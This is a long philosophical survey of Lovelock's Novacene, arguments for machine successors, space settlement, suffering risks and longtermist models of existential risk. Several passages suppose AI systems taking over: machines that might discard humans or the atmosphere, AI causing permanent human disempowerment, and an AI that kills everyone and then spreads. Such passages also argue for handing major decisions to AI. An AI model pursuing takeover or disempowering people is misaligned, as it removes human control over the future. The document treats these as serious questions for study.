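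In his review, *When Computers Rule the World*, Gribbin says he is Lovelock's friend and biographer, and recommends the book. In the full text, which he also posted on Goodreads, he divides the history of life into three ways of using sunlight. Bacteria began to store its energy about 3.4 billion years ago, Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 put the sunlight stored in coal to work, and he expects intelligent machines to turn sunlight directly into information. Gribbin then asks why they should "stop with one star". The need for more energy is a possible motive for leaving, and Bernal had made the same case in 1929, but it still doesn't explain how the machines would travel.

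### Does an empty sky show that we are first?

Lovelock had two reasons for thinking we are alone. The simpler one is that intelligent life has not had enough time to evolve anywhere else. Evolution on Earth took 3.7 billion years to produce a species that understands the cosmos, more than a quarter of the age of the universe. But most stars in the part of our galaxy best suited to life are older than the Sun. A planet that formed two billion years before the Earth and developed at the same pace would have had its own computers two billion years ago.

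Lovelock has a better point about how improbable each stage was, which is the question that matters. He wrote that if the solar system had taken a billion years longer to evolve, the brightening Sun would have ended life before intelligence appeared. Carter's model of hard steps predicts such a late arrival if intelligence usually takes much longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable. Gribbin also defends Lovelock here, and notes that life could be common elsewhere without ever becoming intelligent. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that we are alone, but Lovelock was far more confident than a single planet's history allows when he called our existence a "freakish one-off".

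His other reason is that we see no such machines. If a species like us had appeared earlier, he argued, its AI would by now dominate the universe, and astronomers would easily see it. This is Tipler's argument with self-designing minds in place of probes. It works only if such minds nearly always spread and visibly change what they reach, and if they started early enough for the light from those changes to have reached us. The absence of visible machines is therefore fairly good evidence about our galaxy but much weaker evidence about distant ones.

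Lovelock's caution about the future also weakens his argument about the past. To infer from the empty sky that nobody came before us, he has to assume that machines almost always spread, but he says only that our own "perhaps" will. He could consistently say that machines usually spread but seldom fulfil any cosmic purpose, though he would then have to predict more confidently than he does that ours will spread.

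Others accept Lovelock's forecast about machines but not his conclusion about aliens. The astronomer Seth Shostak, quoted in Powell's *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says*, thinks that most advanced intelligence in the universe is probably synthetic and that machines may already have taken over elsewhere.

### How long would a cool planet keep the peace?

Lovelock put the upper limit for both biological and electronic life on Earth at close to 50°C. He accepted that electronics might survive 200°C, but he based the limit on how the planet would respond to heat. In *Gaia's Fever*, he explains that hot oceans release water vapour, which traps more heat and causes more evaporation. He thought this cycle would become irreversible if the average temperature reached 47°C, and that the Earth would probably pass through a stage when the air at its surface was steam,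 hot and dense enough to dissolve rock. A machine that could work at 100°C would gain little, because the heating would continue past that point.

Lovelock's answer works for machines that have to live on the Earth's surface, but it gives them a reason to protect only whatever keeps the surface cool. Plants and algae remove carbon dioxide, while people currently add it. Crist remarks that it is "not at all clear that humans are necessary". Lovelock told BBC Science Focus that our contribution is "more on the intelligence level than the metabolic level", but he also expected the machines to become thousands of times more intelligent than us. His other suggestion was that they might enjoy having us around, as visitors to Kew Gardens enjoy the plants. That would give us much less security than being needed, since people who love botanical gardens also clear forests for farmland.

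Machines could also replace the plants that cool the Earth. Lovelock himself thought they might put up mirrors to reflect sunlight. In a billion years the Sun will be roughly a tenth brighter, and a screen in space with about the area of Antarctica would block the extra light. Armstrong and Sandberg proposed using half of Mercury to build solar collectors with about three billion times that area. Anyone able to begin that project could build the screen.

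In his review for UnHerd, Tom Chivers, author of a book on the risks of AI, doubts that powerful machines would need to preserve anything recognisable. They might remove the inconvenient atmosphere, or turn the planet into memory banks and processors. If they wanted somewhere cold, they could find it more easily in the outer solar system than on an Earth warmed by an ageing sun.

Newer research gives Lovelock's argument a little support. Centauri Dreams' *The Long Afternoon of Earth* (2024) describes a paper that puts the heat limit for land plants at 338 K, or 65°C, because one grass survives at that temperature on geothermal ground with the help of a fungus. If so, plants might help regulate the climate until runaway heating begins. Machines without mirrors would then still find plants useful for as long as the Earth was habitable.

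Yet the danger that is supposed to unite humans and machines is very distant. Lovelock thought it very unlikely that the whole surface would approach 47°C in the imaginable future, although an asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption could disable the Earth's cooling. The Sun will take several hundred million years to become a serious threat. Powell (2019) asked Lovelock in *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth’s Future* whether the machines would find a way to survive that threat, and he replied that they might not worry about something that would seem so far away to such fast minds. If they don't, the danger gives them little reason to look after us.

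The machines' own waste heat could become a problem much sooner. Krzanowski (2021), in *Novacene*, points out that they would probably need more energy than we do. The world now uses energy at a rate of about 2 × 10¹³ watts. If that grew by 1 per cent a year, the rate Dyson and Kardashev assumed, in about 800 years it would equal half the sunlight the Earth absorbs, which is about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. If the energy came from nuclear power, which Lovelock favoured, its heat would add to that from sunlight. Since a warm body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, the Earth's average temperature would rise from 15°C to 47°C. Extra water vapour would make this happen sooner.

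Machines with such an appetite would have a strong reason to move their industry into space. This supports Lovelock's view that intelligence will leave the Earth, but it also means that the machines might stop depending on the planet within centuries. His fourth step is strongest while the machines are confined to the Earth, whereas his fifth requires them to leave. The two steps are compatible in that order, although shared need would stop protecting us at about the time the expansion began. Machines that left would not necessarily harm us, but Lovelock's reason for expecting them not to would no longer apply.

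Lovelock never claimed that the peace would be permanent. He wrote that the machines will need us "initially at least", and later imagined them replacing plants with solar-powered equivalents, which would leave little oxygen to breathe. He concluded that "Eventually, organic Gaia will probably die." He was less consistent about the timing. Appleyard reports that he gave the Novacene about a century, while in Powell's news report it lasts a billion years or so, after which the machines might migrate to another world. In Powell's interview he called the Novacene "the final era of life". If so, the universe could become intelligent only if some of the machines had left Earth before it ended.

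### Can the universe have a purpose?

Lovelock appealed to Barrow and Tipler to support the idea that this development has a purpose. If they are right that "the universe exists to produce and sustain intelligent life", he wrote, then humans are preparing the way for the next stage, as the first photosynthesising organisms did for us. But Barrow and Tipler had proposed the final anthropic principle as a postulate and called it speculative. Lovelock added no evidence for it, so his conclusion, like theirs, still depends on whether the principle is true.

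The idea that machines will spread intelligence through the universe fits awkwardly with Lovelock's belief that we are alone. If dark energy is constant, light from the Earth can never reach about 95 per cent of the observable universe, so machines from one planet could not make the whole universe intelligent. Tipler dealt with a similar problem in 2007 by concluding that other species must exist, each at work in its own region, but Lovelock's belief rules out that solution.

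Lovelock also argued for the same conclusion from the nature of information. Skelton, in *Book Review*, quotes him as saying that information is "an innate property of the universe" and that conscious beings therefore "must come into existence". The word "information" has two meanings here. In physics, a cloud of gas contains information because it takes a great many bits to specify the position and motion of every atom. The cosmos is already full of information in this sense, so nobody needs to transform it, and its presence does not imply that minds must appear. In everyday use, information is knowledge that somebody has, so it cannot be innate to a universe that began without minds.

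Krzanowski, a philosopher in Krakow, also objects that a cosmos that evolves in order to understand itself would already need some understanding, or at least an urge to acquire it. He calls the idea that Gaia directs its own evolution towards self-awareness "a myth, albeit a nice one".

Lovelock had answered this kind of objection before with Daisyworld, a model that showed how a planet could behave as if it had a goal when the only thing at work was competition between flowers. *Novacene* has no equivalent for the universe, which, as far as anyone knows, does not compete with other universes. The best way to repair the argument is to drop the cosmic purpose and keep the competition. Lovelock told BBC Science Focus that the organism with the most progeny succeeds, and that he expected the same rule to apply to the new machines. Competition of the kind Moravec described could fill many galaxies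 with machines whether or not the universe has a purpose, but it would favour machines that are good at copying themselves over machines that are good at understanding.

Crist reads *Novacene* more generously, as a very old man's attempt to find meaning in his life while believing that humanity was doomed. She counts the many uses of "maybe" and "perhaps" in his favour, as signs that he knew he was speculating. Resurgence calls the book "unapologetically loopy" but finds something comforting in its view of humans as one link in a chain. Both readings suit the passages about the cosmos, but less so the claim about peace, because Lovelock used that claim to tell people that they need not be afraid.

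### The machines of 2026

Krzanowski argued in 2021 that AlphaZero was nowhere near human intelligence and that machines were unlikely to exceed people in general ability in the near term. He was right about AlphaZero, but Lovelock's expectation of rapid progress has held up much better. As of December 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, does a growing share of their research and has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Unlike AlphaZero, which started from a blank slate, these systems first learned from an enormous amount of human writing. They also depend on people for chips and electricity, and none can reproduce itself from raw materials.

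Machines have become more capable, but this has not settled whether they understand anything in the sense that mattered to Lovelock. In Powell's news report, the astrobiologist David Grinspoon objects that forecasts like Lovelock's depend on what consciousness is, which nobody knows. Chivers makes the same point about machines that could settle the galaxy without experiencing it. Lovelock assumed that his cyborgs would be aware, and his pride in them as our offspring depends on that awareness.

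Chivers mainly complains that Lovelock treats the Novacene as inevitable, which would relieve people of responsibility for how it turns out. Crist similarly finds him fatalistic about the climate. The book is less fatalistic in places, where Lovelock urged people to cool the planet while there was still time and wrote that "the fate of the knowing cosmos hangs upon our response". But he gave almost no advice about how to build the machines, because he expected their self-interest to make them good neighbours.

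## 2012 to 2026: whether a universe filled by machines would be good

Lovelock was happy to leave the cosmos to machines, but he assumed that they would be aware of it. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on machines that learn by trial and reward. He welcomes AI and, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), called it the inevitable next step in the evolution of the universe.

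### Is intelligence enough?

Sutton gives his reasons in Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview. Nobody runs the whole world, so nobody can decide for everyone to stop the research. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, and they will carry on past the human level. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. Sutton concludes that machines, or people enhanced by them, will inevitably succeed us.

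A person can believe that forecast and still dread it. Sutton welcomes it as part of a longer history in which dust formed stars, planets gave rise to life, and living things are now making minds by design. He thinks we are free to see those minds as our offspring and take pride in them. In a talk the next year, *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) urged people to meet them with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he also argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, and that in some contexts we might regard them as citizens.

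The comparison with children is appealing because good parents accept that their children will outgrow and disagree with them, but it depends on machines having feelings, which nobody can take for granted. Parents can assume that a child has feelings because the child has the same kind of brain as they do. Sutton's point about slavery also depends on machines having feelings, because a slave is somebody an owner can wrong.

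Dan Faggella, who hosts a series of interviews about what should come after humanity, sets a stricter test. He wants a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that we would gladly let it decide the future of life. In a conversation with the journalist Wright (2026), he discussed the two traits it would need, consciousness and what he calls autopoiesis, the ability to keep developing new powers and forms. The successor need not be human, but a brilliant machine with no experiences would fail his test. In Faggella's *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, the astronomer Martin Rees accepts the condition in the title.

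Bostrom described in *Superintelligence* how a civilisation could fail that test while growing richer. In his scenario, firms in an economy of digital minds compete on cost. A firm saves money by removing whatever a worker doesn't need for the job, such as a love of music. It saves more by handing tasks like planning to specialised programs, until these do all the work and nobody is left to feel anything. Bostrom called the result "a Disneyland without children". Output would rise at every step, so the loss wouldn't show up in economic figures.

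The physicist Max Tegmark argued in *Life 3.0* (2017) that the universe has no meaning except what conscious beings give it, so a cosmos full of unconscious technology would be a waste of space. He thought machines could be conscious because experience depends on how matter processes information, not on what it is made of. Larger minds would think more slowly, however. Light needs about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so a mind that large could have only one galaxy-wide thought in that time. Settlers who wanted as much experience as possible would therefore build many small minds.

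There is not yet a test for whether a machine is conscious. Today's systems learned from human writing, so they would describe feelings convincingly whether or not they had any. On an aggregative view, this uncertainty is a strong reason to find out before handing anything over, because even a very long delay would lose only a tiny share of the future. Lavazza and Vilaça are also cautious in *Human Extinction and AI* (2024). They think human value lies in being sentient, conscious and rational, and they consider a successor that could preserve this value only if a disaster were about to end humanity anyway.

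### Suffering and war on a larger scale

If the settlers do have experiences, some may be terrible. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Brian Tomasik estimates a roughly 70 per cent chance that settling space would cause more suffering than it prevents, even if humans or their descendants stay in control. Settlers might spread wild animals, most of which die young, or run simulations detailed enough to contain creatures that suffer. They might also rely on vast numbers of small programs whose error signals work much like pain, and the programs' owners would have no financial reason to check whether they suffer.

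Tomasik's figure leaves out happiness, so people can accept it and still favour expansion. If settlement multiplied the number of lives by a trillion, and each life had as much happiness as a life today but a thousandth of the suffering, total happiness would grow a trillionfold and total suffering a billionfold. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much weight suffering gets. In *Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill gives suffering about four to ten times the weight of happiness, which would make this future enormously good. Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness can make up for torture would call it a catastrophe.

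David Althaus and Lukas Gloor broadened the concern in a 2016 paper on suffering risks, or "s-risks", meaning events that would cause far more suffering than the Earth has ever contained. Such events could happen without anyone being cruel. Factory farming harms tens of billions of animals a year because people want cheap meat, and settlers could be just as indifferent to suffering in their software.

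Carl Shulman, who has written widely on the long-term future, was more hopeful in 2012. He argued that a probe is mostly fuel, shielding and machinery, which leaves little room for a mind that suffers. He also expected that people who cared could outweigh a lot of accidental misery with few resources, by running minds designed to be as happy as possible. This second argument works only if one life's happiness can make up for another's pain.

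Expansion could also lead to war. In a 2018 article in *Futures*, the philosopher Émile P. Torres argued that scattered settlers would evolve into different species, with different values, and would have extremely powerful weapons. Because messages between them would take years or millennia, no common government could keep the peace, and each group would have a reason to strike first. Torres concluded that we should delay settlement as long as possible.

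Distance also protects the settlers from one another. A fleet that travels 1,000 light years at a tenth of light speed arrives with information 11,000 years out of date, and its target has had all that time to prepare. A fast projectile is more dangerous. At 99 per cent of light speed, a thousand-ton weight has roughly the energy of the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and a planet ten light years away would see it only about five weeks before it hit. Torres's case is therefore strong for neighbours who live on planets, but much weaker for people spread over millions of separate habitats, and weaker still between galaxies.

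Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, was more concerned with our own solar system. In *Dark Skies* (2020) he argued that anyone able to steer an asteroid away from the Earth could also steer one towards it. A rock a kilometre across, moving at 20 kilometres a second, would hit with the energy of about 65,000 megatons of TNT, many times that of all the world's nuclear weapons. He expected colonies on Mars and elsewhere to become rivals of the Earth, and wanted to postpone them while using space for purposes such as arms control. The usual reply is that colonies are insurance against a disaster on Earth. Both points can be right, since colonies would protect against dangers confined to the Earth but would also create new ones, including a war that could outweigh that benefit.

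### Competition at the frontier

These hopes and fears depend on the settlers' values lasting, but competition along the way might change those values. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled settlers who land at a star, grow for a while and then launch "seeds" towards new ones. The first seed to reach a star keeps it, because nobody can enforce a claim to an empty one. If a colony has the resources to launch N seeds, and A must set out for one to arrive, it founds N/A new colonies on average.

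At the leading edge, competition pushes N/A down to exactly 1. If each colony at the front founded two more, a colony that launched earlier or aimed further would lose more seeds but could still found more than one colony, and its descendants would pull ahead. Others would do the same until they had no growth left to trade for speed. If each colony could send a million seeds, 999,999 of them would perish.

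Settlers would also devote a lot of resources to making seeds tougher. If the danger per light year is constant and only one plain seed in a trillion gets through, doubling the average distance a seed travels before it is destroyed would let one in a million through. Doubling that distance again would let one in a thousand through.

Hanson compared the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves "slow-burning trunks mostly untouched". Colonists who fell behind would hurry to catch up instead of building anything lasting. The frontier would eventually belong to descendants who valued staying in front, whatever the founders had wanted. He also used this to explain how a settled region might look empty to us.

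The result depends on colonies having different values and on enough generations passing for selection to work. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, added that it depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. He had also pointed out that the original model barely covered slower settlers with other preferences. A second wave travelling at 90 per cent of the first wave's speed could still reach 73 per cent as much space. Patient settlers could live on what the first wave left behind, if the first wave let them.

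Selection has little effect under Armstrong and Sandberg's plan to send a probe straight to each galaxy, because the plan needs only two or three rounds of copying instead of 20,000. If one variety of probe leaves 0.1 per cent more descendants per round than another, it will be 0.3 per cent more common after three rounds, but about 480 million times as common after 20,000. *Space races*, a later paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, acknowledges that the plan is not designed for speed, so rivals within the same civilisation might choose a different one. If the plan is followed, the values that spread are largely those of whoever controls the launchers at home.

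### Could good settlers keep up?

In 2012, Shulman argued that good values would barely slow a civilisation's spread through the universe. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that set out at about the same time: the Eudaimonians, who want to fill the universe with happy lives, and the Locusts, who want only to spread as fast as possible. In his account, the Eudaimonians can behave exactly like Locusts until they reach the last accessible galaxies, and only then start creating happy lives. Their probes need one extra instruction, which might take up a billionth of the memory and slow them by a trillionth, leaving them a hundredth of a light year behind after 10 billion light years.

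The argument works only because the reachable universe is finite. In endless space any difference in speed would eventually be decisive, and even in our universe a fairly small one would be. Suppose that the two civilisations start at the same moment, a distance d apart, and that one is k times as fast as the other. If we ignore the stretching of space, the slower one ends up with a sphere of radius

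kd / (k² − 1)

and the faster one gets everything else. With a starting distance of ten light years, this gives:

| How much slower the Eudaimonians are | What they end up with |
|---|---|
| One part in a hundred | A region 1,000 light years across |
| One part in a million | A region 10 million light years across, roughly the size of the Local Group |
| One part in a trillion | About half the reachable universe |

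Slightly slower probes can still arrive first if they leave early enough. Probes that are slower by one part in a million fall about 10,000 years behind over 10 billion light years, so a head start longer than that would still get them there first.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on the risks of AI, took up the question in his talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025) and separated two problems. The first is a wasteful race, in which each side burns resources to get ahead of the other, though both would prefer to go slower. They can escape by making a binding agreement, which better technology might help them do. The harder problem is a rival like the Locusts, who have no interest in an agreement because they want to burn resources.

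Shulman's reasoning is an example of what Carlsmith, following the AI researcher Paul Christiano, calls the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that people with good values can copy whatever works for their rivals, and differ only in how they finally use the resources they win. The assumption fails if winning requires acts that good people refuse to commit, such as lying or causing great suffering. Good people may also be at a disadvantage if they have fragile humans to protect, or spend resources on ensuring that their descendants share their values. Locusts might burn a whole galaxy to travel 1 per cent faster to the next, while anyone who wanted to use the galaxy would hesitate.

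Shulman had an answer to that last case. Early in the race, the Eudaimonians would burn as much as the Locusts wherever doing so gained them more territory than it used up. Near the limit, they would stop burning because there would be nowhere further to go. Half the volume of a sphere lies in the outer 21 per cent of its radius, so they could keep half their galaxies even if they burned everything closer in. But they would also have to defend those galaxies against Locusts who had run out of places to go. Carlsmith is amazed at how confident many of his acquaintances are that defenders have the advantage in space.

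The obvious remedy is to prevent such rivals from arising, or at least from growing powerful. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need much of this, and he finds it frightening, because an authority strong enough to forbid certain values everywhere could become a tyranny or end all experiment and growth. He adds that a universe of Locusts might be less bleak than it sounds. They would have to be highly intelligent to build starships and fight one another, and if consciousness comes with any mind that can model itself, they would be conscious too. He thinks pleasure is less likely to survive, and kindness to the weak less likely still. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk guessed that leaving Locusts unchecked would lose about 20 per cent of the future's expected value, but agreed that serious precautions would be necessary if attackers have the advantage.

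### How far short a good future might fall

Even settlers with no Locusts to fight could waste most of what they had. MacAskill, who works at the research group Forethought, made this the theme of his 2025 essays. In one of them, he and Fin Moorhouse argue that a near-best future is a narrow target. In *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill divides the prospects for the long-term future into two factors.

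*Surviving* is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) counts a loss as near-total if it leaves the future's value within 0.1 percentage points of zero. Such a loss could come from extinction or from permanent disempowerment, for instance by AI. *Flourishing* is the expected value of the future if we survive, as a share of the value of a "best feasible future", one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

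The expected value of the future is then roughly Surviving times Flourishing. MacAskill's example puts Surviving at 80 per cent and Flourishing at 10 per cent, for a total of 8 per cent. Removing every threat to survival would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 per cent of the best feasible value. Making every future in which we survive as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent, which is 36 times as much. The ratio changes a great deal with the estimates:

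| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from certain survival | Gain from ideal flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 9,801 |

Flourishing is the larger problem whenever its percentage is lower than that of Surviving. MacAskill pointed out, in a reply quoted in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, that if Flourishing is at 10 per cent, it remains the larger problem until the risk of catastrophe reaches 90 per cent, though the argument gets much weaker as the risk rises.

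MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that Flourishing may be as low as 10 per cent because a future's value may be the product of many factors, such as how happy its people are, how free they are and how they treat digital minds. Six factors scored 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.02. If five factors each take a random value between 0 and 1, the average product is 0.03, while the best one in a thousand is about 0.48. A typical future would have about a fifteenth of the value of an excellent one.

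A single mistake could ruin a future even if its inhabitants loved it. They might be wrong about what matters, and fill the galaxies with blissful machines when knowledge and friendship also matter, or with lives of striving and friendship when only bliss matters. They might also divide the stars badly, so MacAskill wants rules for space.

The "common-sense utopia" that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, with a hundred billion free and happy people, sounds close to ideal but would fall far short if value grows in proportion to resources. On that view, even a perfect society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the value within reach. The view that value has a ceiling can avoid this conclusion, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that most versions of it are demanding in another way. Suppose that a utopia around one star gets us more than halfway to the ceiling, and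 that equal amounts of good and bad count equally but have separate ceilings. A civilisation around 10²² stars then loses more than half of its value if there is a hell around just one of them.

Another option is to subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, but MacAskill and Moorhouse find the implications implausible. A future in which the joy in millions of galaxies exactly balanced the misery in others would be no better than extinction, yet adding one happy solar system would make it mostly great. They therefore conclude that few reasonable views make a near-best future easy to reach.

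MacAskill and Moorhouse's way of measuring value is open to challenge. They define it by gambles, so a future has 10 per cent of the best feasible value if it is as good as a 10 per cent chance of the best future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction. Anyone who puts a common-sense utopia at 10 per cent must therefore think an 11 per cent chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guarantee of that utopia. Most people would probably find that absurd. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit their view is not intuitively obvious, and note that someone could think the gamble better but still wrong to take. I still think this reaction is evidence that ordinary values are easier to satisfy than theirs.

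A small percentage can also mislead. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* includes a warning that a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value need not be barren, since our world without its pain and harm might have no more value than that.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* points out another flaw in the product of factors. Multiplying numbers between 0 and 1 never gives a negative result, but a future full of suffering animals or mistreated digital minds could be worse than nothing. The simple formula in *The Basic Case* likewise assumes that Flourishing is positive on average. If Tomasik's fears are justified and suffering counts for enough, average Flourishing is negative, and raising the odds of survival does harm.

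MacAskill thinks the strongest objection is that we may not be able to do much about Flourishing, so he puts the two problems only in the same range of priority. The ratio of 36 compares the sizes of the problems but leaves out how much a year's work would help solve either. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* adds that we can hardly predict the effects of acting now. For example, a space treaty signed this decade might get in the way of a better one that superintelligent advisers could draft later.

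Another argument in MacAskill's favour is that a world that needs saving from catastrophe is more likely to be badly run. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with Flourishing at 19 per cent and a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with Flourishing at 1 per cent and a 38 per cent risk. Average Flourishing is 10 per cent. But if somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95 per cent chance that the world is the badly run one. The expected Flourishing of the rescued world is therefore only 1.9 per cent, and the rescue is worth about a fifth of what it would be at the 10 per cent average.

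If only a narrow range of futures would be good, someone has to steer towards it, which raises the question of successors again. An article in Forethought's newsletter argues for eventually handing major decisions to AI systems that would revise their values after careful reflection, because locking in anything close to present human values would probably lose almost everything of value. Such systems might reach conclusions that people today would find alien or repellent. In Faggella's *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*, Carlsmith proposes that the successor should be a whole civilisation, made wiser with the help of AI. More people could then object if the machines' reflections went wrong, but their objections would matter only if they had kept enough power.

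## 2019 to 2026: what the prospect implies for present priorities

Longtermists hold that what we ought to do today depends mainly on how our actions might affect the far future. The obvious objection is that nobody can predict those effects. The philosopher Christian Tarsney first circulated a mathematical model of this objection in 2019 and published it in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2022).

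### How quickly influence fades

The future gets larger the further ahead we look, but our influence over it gets weaker. If people today help civilisation through a dangerous period, a later event may still wipe out the difference they made. A war could destroy civilisation anyway, or another species could have evolved, or arrived from elsewhere, and taken our place if we had gone extinct. If such events happen at an average rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened by year t is e^(−rt).

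Settlers who spread in all directions at a steady speed fill a sphere, so on an aggregative view the value they create each year grows as t³. Let v be a constant that covers their speed, the density of stars and the value of settling each one. The expected value of having survived is then

∫ v t³ e^(−rt) dt = 6v/r⁴

over all future time. The fourth power appears when time is measured in units of 1/r, the average wait for the first such event. With x = rt, the integral becomes v/r⁴ times the integral of x³e^(−x), which is 3 × 2 × 1, or 6. Doubling r therefore divides the value by 16.

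Tarsney used a fuller version to compare two grants of $1 million. One pays for vitamin A supplements, which save a life for about $3,000, so the grant buys about 10,000 years of healthy life. The other pays for research on preventing pandemics that could end civilisation. He deliberately chose figures unfavourable to the research. He supposed that if all of humanity worked only on survival for the next 1,000 years, its chance of lasting that long would rise by one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that labour, and so adds 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to the chance. He also assumed that settlers would then leave at a tenth of the speed of light, and that 300 million people would live around the average star.

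| Yearly chance of an event that wipes out our influence | Value of the research if settlers spread (health grant = 1) | Value if everyone stays in the solar system | When 99% of the value has arrived, if settlers spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 540 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 | 10,000 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.0001 | 100,000 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.001 | 1 million years |
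| 1 in a million | 47 million | 0.01 | 5.6 million years |

The two grants are equally good if the chance of such an event is about one in 7,400 a year, or 1.3 per cent a century. If the chance is much lower than one in a million a year, the research is worth trillions of times as much as the health grant, although the calculation for those cases uses ten times as many stars in the Virgo Supercluster as Tarsney gives in his text. If humanity stays on Earth, the research is worth at most six times as much, even with no risk for 500 million years. On these figures, the case for the research depends almost entirely on expansion into space.

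These figures may be far too pessimistic, though. Tarsney also cites an estimate that $100 billion could cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, so $1 million would cut it by one in ten million. If the catastrophe would otherwise kill the eight billion people now alive, the research would save 800 of them on average, against 333 for the vitamins. A donor who believes that estimate can choose the research without considering space settlement.

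Tarsney then allowed for uncertainty about the model itself. He gave expansion a one-in-1,000 chance and, if it happens, a one-in-1,000 chance that r is as low as one in a million per year. That makes a one-in-a-million chance of a value of 47 million, so the research is worth 47 times the health grant. A further one-in-a-million chance that settlers surround their stars with computers running happy minds raises this to about 160 billion. The comparison strongly favors longtermism, but because of futures given very low probabilities in the calculation.

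### One century's risk for one century's value

People who want to reduce existential risk usually stress how high it is. David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argued that a high risk tends to weaken their case. He started from a simple model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, in which every century has the same value v and the same risk q of extinction. If humanity gets through this century, it can expect to last 1/q centuries, counting this one. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of getting through by fq, so the gain is

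fq × v/q = fv

and q cancels out. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only as much as one century. At a risk of 20 per cent, it adds 20 percentage points to the chance of having five centuries. At 1 per cent, it adds one percentage point to the chance of having a hundred.

Expansion raises the total, but continuing risk limits the increase. Suppose successive centuries were worth 1, 8, 27, 64 and so on, as cubic growth implies. Removing this century's risk would then be worth about 600 times the first century's value if the risk were a constant 20 per cent a century, and about six million times if it were 1 per cent. Both figures are large, but far below the scale of Bostrom's 10⁵⁸ lives. Tarsney's model gives a similar result. With a lasting risk of 20 per cent a century, his research grant would be worth about a fifty-thousandth as much as the health grant.

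To get astronomical values, longtermists need the risk to fall soon and to stay very low. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis. Here is what it does to the simple model, without any growth, if the risk is 20 per cent a century at first and later drops to one in a million:

| How long the risk stays at 20% a century | Value of removing all of this century's risk |
|---|---|
| Forever | 1 century |
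| 50 centuries, counting this one | 4.6 centuries |
| 10 centuries | 27,000 centuries |
| This century only | 200,000 centuries |

A drop in risk that comes 5,000 years from now would hardly help, because humanity would almost certainly be gone by then. According to a summary of his later paper on the moral mathematics of existential risk, Thorstad thinks leading models leave out relevant parameters and so inflate the value of reducing risk by many orders of magnitude. For example, in 2014 Bostrom multiplied his populations by a billion years. For humanity to have even a one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long, its average risk would have to be below about one in 700,000 per century.

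The best reply is that nobody knows whether the risk will fall. A person who gives only one chance in 1,000 to the last row of the table, and otherwise expects a constant 20 per cent, should still value a safe century at about 200 centuries. The optimistic possibility dominates this average because it contains nearly all the future centuries. Thorstad's argument is therefore very effective against anyone who is sure that the risk will stay high, but much less so against someone who is unsure.

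### Would settlers be safer?

Many people expect existential risk to fall because humanity will spread into space. In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a critique of Thorstad, Matthew Rendall (2024) thinks that existential risks are multiplying and that we can't escape them by dealing with one at a time, so in the long run we will need "a real game-changer".

If ten settlements each have a 20 per cent chance of dying out in a given century, independently of one another, the chance that all ten die out in that century is about one in ten million. The argument depends on a risk that low. But if there is also a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster that destroys all of them, the combined risk is about one in 1,000, and adding another thousand settlements would not reduce it.

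Asteroids and volcanoes strike one planet at a time, so settling other planets protects well against them, but they are a small part of the total risk. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in ten from AI, one in 30 from engineered pandemics, and one in 10,000 from all natural causes together. A colony might escape a pandemic if it cut off all traffic early enough and could make everything it needed.

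An AI that can build spacecraft would be much harder to escape. Settlers who left 1,000 years before it at a tenth of the speed of light would be 100 light years away when the AI set out. Travelling at half the speed of light, it would catch them in 250 years. Software sent by radio could reach any colony with a receiver even sooner. Settlers would be safe from such an AI only if they had defences that worked or were too far away for anything to reach them, and distance will give that protection only once the expansion of space has cut the galaxy groups off from one another.

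In Tarsney's example, the aim is for the reachable universe to contain an intelligent civilisation. Machines that killed everyone and then spread would count as one, so by his definition that outcome is not a loss. Whether it is a catastrophe depends on what the machines are like, which his model leaves out.

The timing is also a problem, because his settlers set out 1,000 years from now, and by Thorstad's reasoning that much more time at high risk already removes most of the benefit. If the time of perils is to end early enough to matter much, something on Earth will probably have to end it, such as reliable control of AI and dangerous biology.

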